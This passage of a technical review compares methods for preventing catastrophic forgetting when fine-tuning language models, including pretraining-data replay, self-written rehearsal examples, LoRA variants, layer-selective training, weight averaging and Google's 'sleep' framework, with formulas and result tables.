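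HAT's protection is also less complete than it first seemed. *Continual Training of Language Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) reports that RoBERTa still forgot with HAT when its pretraining continued on one subject area after another. The paper attributes this to a "butterfly effect", presumably meaning that small changes that get past the masks grow as they pass through the layers.

Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) found that weight penalties could work without any stored examples when new classes kept arriving, so the broad claim that these penalties fail was too strong. They also found that, on a pretrained model, penalizing changes to all weights equally worked better than EWC. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the opposite in a network trained from scratch. A pretrained model may need to change so little that an equal penalty no longer blocks new learning. The 2022 experiments used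 images, so their results may not carry over to text.

The more basic assumption, that fine-tuning erases what BERT knows about old classes, has held up worst. Much of the forgetting these benchmarks measured was in the output layer, and Zheng and colleagues' SEQ\*, which mostly freezes weights, often matched or beat far more complex methods. Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. For example, *NIRANTAR* (2025), which tests speech recognition in new languages and domains, includes both EWC and replay.

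The scores are weak evidence about current models. Wu and colleagues' largest model had 125 million weights, and each class in their tests needed its own vector in a new classifier. A current model writes its answer using its existing output layer. Given a written list of 150 categories, it can often sort a customer's request into one of them without fine-tuning.

LAMOL is the closest of these experiments to current practice, because GPT-2 generated its answers as text. The model still forgot heavily without old examples and very little with them, so the benefit of replay isn't limited to BERT's classifiers. But Sun and colleagues tested GPT-2 only on the tasks in the sequence, not on the general abilities it had from pretraining, which a developer fine-tuning a large model today is most likely to lose.

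## Preventing forgetting in large generative models

Replay works well when the old examples are still available. For a large generative model, they include a pretraining corpus of up to trillions of tokens, which the model's developer has often not published. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, add that replaying a public substitute can require too many resources, since a model such as Gemma 3 covers more than 140 languages.

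Pretraining teaches translation, arithmetic and countless facts at the same time, with no clear division into tasks, so nobody can store a few examples of each task or tell the model which task a question belongs to. Methods such as HAT, which gives each task its own units, therefore can't protect what a model learned in pretraining. Developers can still train on a sample of general text, restrict how the weights change, or repair the weights afterward.

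### One percent of pretraining text

The sample of pretraining text can be very small. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune and colleagues at Apple pretrained five GPT-type models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text. They then did 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and program code. The new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up 0 to 5% of the training mixture.

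In each run, the loss on unseen text of the new kind fell and then rose as the model overfitted. The researchers took the model at the lowest point and fitted a formula for its loss on pretraining text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens and $p$ is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with $D$ because the model can train for longer before it overfits. Mixing in pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model $1+Bp$ times as large.

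For scientific papers, $A$ is 1,523, $B$ is 544, $\alpha$ is 0.74, $\beta$ is 0.30 and $E$ is 0.06. For a model with 109 million weights and 9 million new tokens, $D^{\beta}$ is about 122 and $N^{\alpha}$ is about 887,000. Without pretraining text, the middle term is 1,523 × 122 / 887,000, or 0.21, and adding $E$ gives a rise in loss of 0.27. With 1% pretraining text, the model behaves as if it were 6.4 times as large, and the middle term falls to 0.05. The table gives the predicted rise for three of the model sizes.

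| Weights | No pretraining text | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 109 million | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% pretraining text is enough to prevent forgetting of that text, but their formula supports a slightly weaker claim. The benefit depends on the new text. Mixing in 1% divides the middle term by about 28 for mathematics problems, by 4 for scientific papers and by only 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text and causes less forgetting anyway. No amount of mixing removes $E$. The researchers attribute this constant to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of lowering it during pretraining.

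A second formula describes the lowest loss a model reaches on the new text before it overfits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

The constants have different values here. Doubling the model size or the amount of data shrinks the part of the loss above $E$ by a fixed percentage:

| New text | Twice the weights | Twice the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 11% | 7% |
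| Mathematics problems | 4% | 12% |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 1% |

More data therefore helps most when the new text is unlike the pretraining text. This formula leaves out the share of pretraining text because it made little difference, although a small share sometimes reduced overfitting when new data were scarce.

The typical error was 0.49% of the loss for the first formula and 0.89% for the second. When fitted only on models of up to 334 million weights and 3 million tokens, the first formula predicted the larger runs with an error of 0.83%. For a loss of 3, that is an error of 0.025, which is small compared with the total but more than a third of a rise of 0.07.

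This requires little old text. One run with a 1% share of pretraining text had used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its lowest loss. Longer runs need more, because a model that repeatedly sees the same few old passages will overfit those too.

The experiments measured next-word prediction in fairly small models. Specific abilities may not follow the same pattern, since Thede and colleagues got uneven results when they mixed in general examples.

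### Old text that helps with the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a larger benefit for the new task. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. Models that also replayed web text during fine-tuning reached a lower loss on the new material. Matching that loss without replay would have required 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code.

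Replay may help because it slightly dampens a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning and makes overfitting a small dataset less likely. It stopped helping when most of the fine-tuning data had already appeared in pretraining.

The pretraining text of Llama 3.1 8B is unpublished, so Kotha and Liang replayed other data in its place. Replaying public web text while the model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. Replaying general instruction data raised its accuracy at navigating websites, which was 32.9% without replay, by up to 4.5%. General instruction data worked better than demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. With a replay share of $\rho$, a model needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps to train on the same amount of new data, so a 20% share adds a quarter to the training time.

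Replay can't fully make up for a subject being rare in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including data from a specialized field early in pretraining improved results at every replay setting tested.

### Rehearsal on examples the model writes

If the old examples are missing, the model can write substitutes. LAMOL had to train GPT-2 to do this, but a larger model can continue from examples in its prompt. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, used this ability in three steps:

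1. The original model, before any fine-tuning, reads two examples of an old task and writes a new one. The researchers use the original because fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.
2. The latest fine-tuned model replaces the answer with its own, which preserves what it has learned since.
3. A program sorts the results into 20 clusters by similarity and keeps those nearest the center of each cluster, to get a varied set of typical examples.

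They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sequences of five and ten tasks from SuperNI, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. The five-task sequence covered answering questions, writing questions, judging sentiment, summarizing and translating. Scores, out of 100, measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces in the right order. The five-task scores are averaged over three task orders.

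| Training | Five tasks | Backward transfer | Ten tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.0 | −42.4 | 17.3 | −53.6 |
| Replay of 1% of real examples | 49.7 | −4.0 | 60.6 | −5.7 |
| Replay of 10% of real examples | 50.3 | −3.0 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Self-written examples | 52.2 | −0.8 | 63.2 | −1.6 |
| Joint training | 53.1 | – | 64.7 | – |

Examples written by the model worked better than real ones, perhaps because the answers were its own, as in on-policy training. The method still used some old data, because its prompts included 1% of the real examples, or 20 per task, although a developer could write similar ones by hand.

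A model may not even need a prompt to generate replay text, since Marek and colleagues got useful text from a start-of-document marker alone. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses the base model to rebuild general instruction data, then mixes it with the new data. Developers who have some of the original data can combine it with generated text. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining published training data of the open model Nemotron 3 Super with conversations and reasoning that the unmodified model wrote. Generating replay examples also lets developers choose which abilities to protect.

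### What LoRA learns and forgets

LoRA needs no old text at all. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma\,BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The factor $\gamma$ scales the correction. Either $A$ or $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can act in.

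A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 parameters (2 × 4,096 × 16), or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, on Llama-2-7B. They continued its pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics, or fine-tuned it on instructions in those subjects. The "new" scores are the best on programming or grade-school math problems, and the "general" scores are averages over three tests of common sense and science. LoRA's rank is 256, except for the general score after fine-tuning on code instructions, where it is 64.

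| Training data | New, full | New, LoRA | General, full | General, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

In the code experiments, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning. On code instructions, it also learned as much when its rank was high, but with the more usual rank of 16 it scored only 35.8 after four epochs. On mathematics, LoRA learned less or about the same and forgot nearly as much. A model that changes less will forget less, so Biderman and colleagues also compared the methods at equal scores on the new subject. LoRA had the better trade-off for code but the worse one for mathematics.

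Later comparisons also disagree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but more at high learning rates. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for training on sequences of tasks, reports that Llama-3-8B averaged 46.3 after sequential training with LoRA and 27.5 after full fine-tuning, but Llama-2-7B averaged 21.6 with LoRA and 26.3 with full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues had also found more forgetting with LoRA.

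Developers can add a penalty to LoRA similar to the one EWC adds to full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes weight changes in directions where the loss on general text rises steeply. This preserved about four percentage points more of the model's original abilities than plain LoRA, but a stronger penalty slowed learning. Estimating how steeply the loss rises requires some general text, and a broader selection protected the model better.

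### Corrections that don't overlap

In a sequence of tasks, each task can have its own LoRA correction. O-LoRA, a method from 2023, freezes the earlier corrections and adds a penalty that keeps the new one orthogonal to them. With two tasks, the output for an input vector $x$ is

$$Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

and training tries to keep $A_1A_2^{\top}$ close to zero. The rows of $A_1$ are the directions in which the first correction reads its input, so the second correction then reads different ones.

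Suppose the first correction depends only on the first of three numbers in $x$, and the second depends only on the second number. The two corrections are perfectly orthogonal, but the second still changes the output for an old text with the vector (2, 1, 0). It has no effect on an old text with the vector (2, 0, 1), because the second number is zero. The method therefore protects old tasks fully only if their texts' vectors have no component in the directions the new correction uses. It also doesn't identify the directions that matter for pretrained abilities, since pretraining left no separate correction to avoid. Each new task also uses up some of the available directions.

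### Training only some layers

LayRA (Owodunni and Kumar) applies LoRA to only the first ten and last two layers, and also trains the input vectors and the output layer. This choice is based on studies of multilingual models, in which the early layers seem to process text in its own language, the middle layers work in something close to English, and the last layers translate back. Adding a language should then mainly require changes to the first and last layers.

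Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili, Galician or Urdu, then tested it in the new language and in languages it already knew. The table shows the Swahili model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Training | Swahili | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 49.0 |
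| All weights | 45.5 | 52.9 | 44.4 | 34.2 |
| All weights in the first and last layers | 46.7 | 55.1 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| LoRA in every layer | 47.7 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 45.3 |
| LayRA | 45.3 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

Full training reduced performance in Hindi almost to the level of guessing. Both forms of LoRA prevented most of that loss, and the choice of layers mattered much less than the use of LoRA. LayRA retained more Hindi than ordinary LoRA but less Spanish, and it learned less Swahili. Across four tests and all the new languages, the two methods' average scores with Llama differed by at most about 1.2 points.

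Urdu gave the worst results in Llama. Its script is rare in Llama's vocabulary, so the model splits Urdu words into many small pieces. Qwen 2.5, which supports Arabic script, retained its old languages better when learning Urdu than when learning Swahili.

Which layers to train depends on what is new. Zheng, Cai and colleagues reduced forgetting of invented facts by freezing the bottom layers, whereas LayRA trains them. Their new questions were in a language the model already knew, so the bottom layers had less to learn. *Enemray* (2026) uses LayRA's choice of layers for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, and trains 12 of a model's 42 layers during continued pretraining. Its later supervised stage adapts every layer, so the middle layers stay fixed only during continued pretraining.

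### Averaging old and new weights

Merging combines two models by averaging their weights. To recover lost abilities, a developer can mix the fine-tuned model with the original:

$$\theta = (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Interpolating between the weights of the old model and the fine-tuned one works because both losses are often roughly quadratic along the line between them. If $\mu$ is the fraction of the distance moved toward the fine-tuned model, the damage to old abilities grows with $\mu^2$, while the share of the new learning that is lost is $(1-\mu)^2$. At $\mu = 0.5$, 25% of the damage and 75% of the gain remain. At $\mu = 0.7$, 49% of the damage and 91% of the gain remain.

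*Model Merging* (2026) describes merging as common but little studied. One of its examples comes from *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025), in which a language model lost its ability to follow instructions when trained on animal sounds and regained it through merging. Developers can also merge during training. *ORBIT* (2026) does this by averaging in the original weights according to how far the model has moved from them.

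Merging fails when the models' weights are so far apart that the loss between them is no longer bowl-shaped. Harmon and colleagues found that mixing in even a small share of the base model made two of three fine-tuned models worse, one of them severely. They suspect the weights had moved unusually far during fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir, by contrast, trained for a much shorter time and recovered about three quarters of the lost performance by averaging.

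Averaging the weights of two models also fails when the models have learned different things. Suppose one model's change to three weights is (1, 1, 0) and another's is (1, 0, 1). Their average is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps the shared change in full but only half of each separate change. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports this pattern in image models, where merging preserved shared knowledge but degraded knowledge specific to one task.

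Owodunni and Kumar consider merging a good way to add two languages that arrive at different times. Their results for choosing the right ending to a story, where guessing scores 50%, are less encouraging:

| Training | Swahili | Galician | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| Both languages at once | 62.1 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Galician, then Swahili | 58.4 | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Swahili, then Galician | 57.5 | 67.9 | 75.5 |
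| Trained separately, then averaged | 56.5 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Averaging preserved English as well as joint training did, but it preserved hardly any Swahili. The model trained on Swahili alone had scored 63.7 in Swahili, while the Galician model had dropped to 50.7, so averaging the two weakened the first model's Swahili performance.

### Google's sleep framework

All these methods fit new knowledge into either a model of fixed size or a small correction. Google Research's announcement *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026) presents a method that adds weights as the model learns. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The model has a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The faster blocks hold recent information, and the slower ones hold older information.

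"Sleep" begins when a fast block is due for an update that could overwrite what it holds. The program computes the update but doesn't apply it yet. It adds a small low-rank network, called an expert, to the next slower block, then trains only this expert until the model with the update gives nearly the same outputs as the model without it. Using the older version as the teacher, the training pushes the new version to match the teacher's probabilities on text the new version generates, and rewards it for completing the teacher's passages much as the teacher does. Finally, the program applies the update and clears the fast block's own experts to make room.

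In the second stage, "dreaming", the model reads new material and writes practice examples about it. It also uses a randomly chosen expert when writing, to bring in unrelated knowledge. The program uses gradients to pick the most promising examples, adds a few at random, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. The model receives a reward for examples that improve a copy's test score, so it learns to write more useful ones.

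In one experiment, models had to learn facts from Wikipedia passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the passages. SEAL, the main competing method, also trains a model to write its own practice material. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
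| Sleep, four block speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain came from the practice examples, which SEAL also uses. On visual puzzles that a model must solve from a few examples, the success rate was 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzle tasks. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 79.2% with sleep, 76.6% with self-distillation, 76.4% with the reinforcement learning method GRPO and 75.5% with supervised fine-tuning. Removing the weights that sleep adds lowered its score only to 78.2%.

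These figures measure new learning, while two other experiments tested retention. When Llama models learned new classes in sequence on three text datasets, including CLINC150, the sleep method was more accurate than EWC, prompting and a method that uses an external classifier. The comparison did not include replay, and CLINC150 is a weak test of memory because its classes are easy to separate.

The other experiment is more convincing. Models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining. A model that learned only from its prompt lost most of its gains when it had to learn both in sequence, and supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one language. A model trained with the sleep method, using three rounds of consolidation, translated both almost as well as models that had learned only one. Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation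 without dreaming here, so storing new information in added weights seems to reduce forgetting. No test has yet shown whether it does so better than replaying a few old examples.

### Tests with long sequences of tasks

The most common benchmark for such comparisons on generative models is TRACE, which dates from 2023 and has no connection with the training method of the same name. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), it has eight tasks in a fixed order, each with 5,000 training and 500 test examples:

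| Task | What the model does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Classifies the stance of a text | Exact match |
| FOMC | Classifies statements of the US central bank | Exact match |
| MeetingBank | Summarizes meetings | Overlap with a reference |
| Py150 | Completes Python code | Task-specific |
| ScienceQA | Answers science questions | First letter of the answer |
| NumGLUE-cm, NumGLUE-ds | Reasons with numbers (two tasks) | Exact match |
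| 20Minuten | Simplifies German news | Overlap with a reference |

Researchers still use it with recent models. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a replay share of 1%. *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) learns 112 soft prompts for the eight tasks and mixes old and new data in equal parts for one step of its training. Scores from the two setups aren't comparable, because the second gives the model far more old data.

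TRACE's exact matching can count a change in answer format as forgetting. Its fixed task order is another weakness, because order can affect results. On the five SuperNI tasks, sequentially fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave final scores from 23.9 to 42.1 depending on the order, a larger difference than that between most methods.

### What each method requires

The choice often depends on what a developer has available.

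| Method | Old data | Extra memory | Extra computing | Knowledge of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pretraining text | A small sample or similar public text | Storage for the sample | About 1% more steps at a 1% share | None |
| Self-written examples | None, or a few examples for the prompt | The written examples | Writing and selecting them | When a new task begins |
| LoRA | None | Less than full fine-tuning | Often longer training | None |
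| LoRA with a curvature penalty | A sample of general text | A record of the curvature | Estimating the curvature | None |
| Orthogonal LoRA | None | One correction per task | A small penalty at each step | When a new task begins |
| LayRA | None | Less than full fine-tuning | Tests to choose the layers | What kind of material is new |
| Averaging with the original | None | A copy of the original weights | Tests to choose the proportions | None |
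| Sleep framework | None, since the model writes its own | New experts | High, with many trial fine-tunings | A scored task for dreaming |

Developers can also combine methods. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on successive tasks using LoRA alone, it lost more than 40 points on old tasks. Adding rehearsal on examples the model had generated prevented nearly all of this forgetting.
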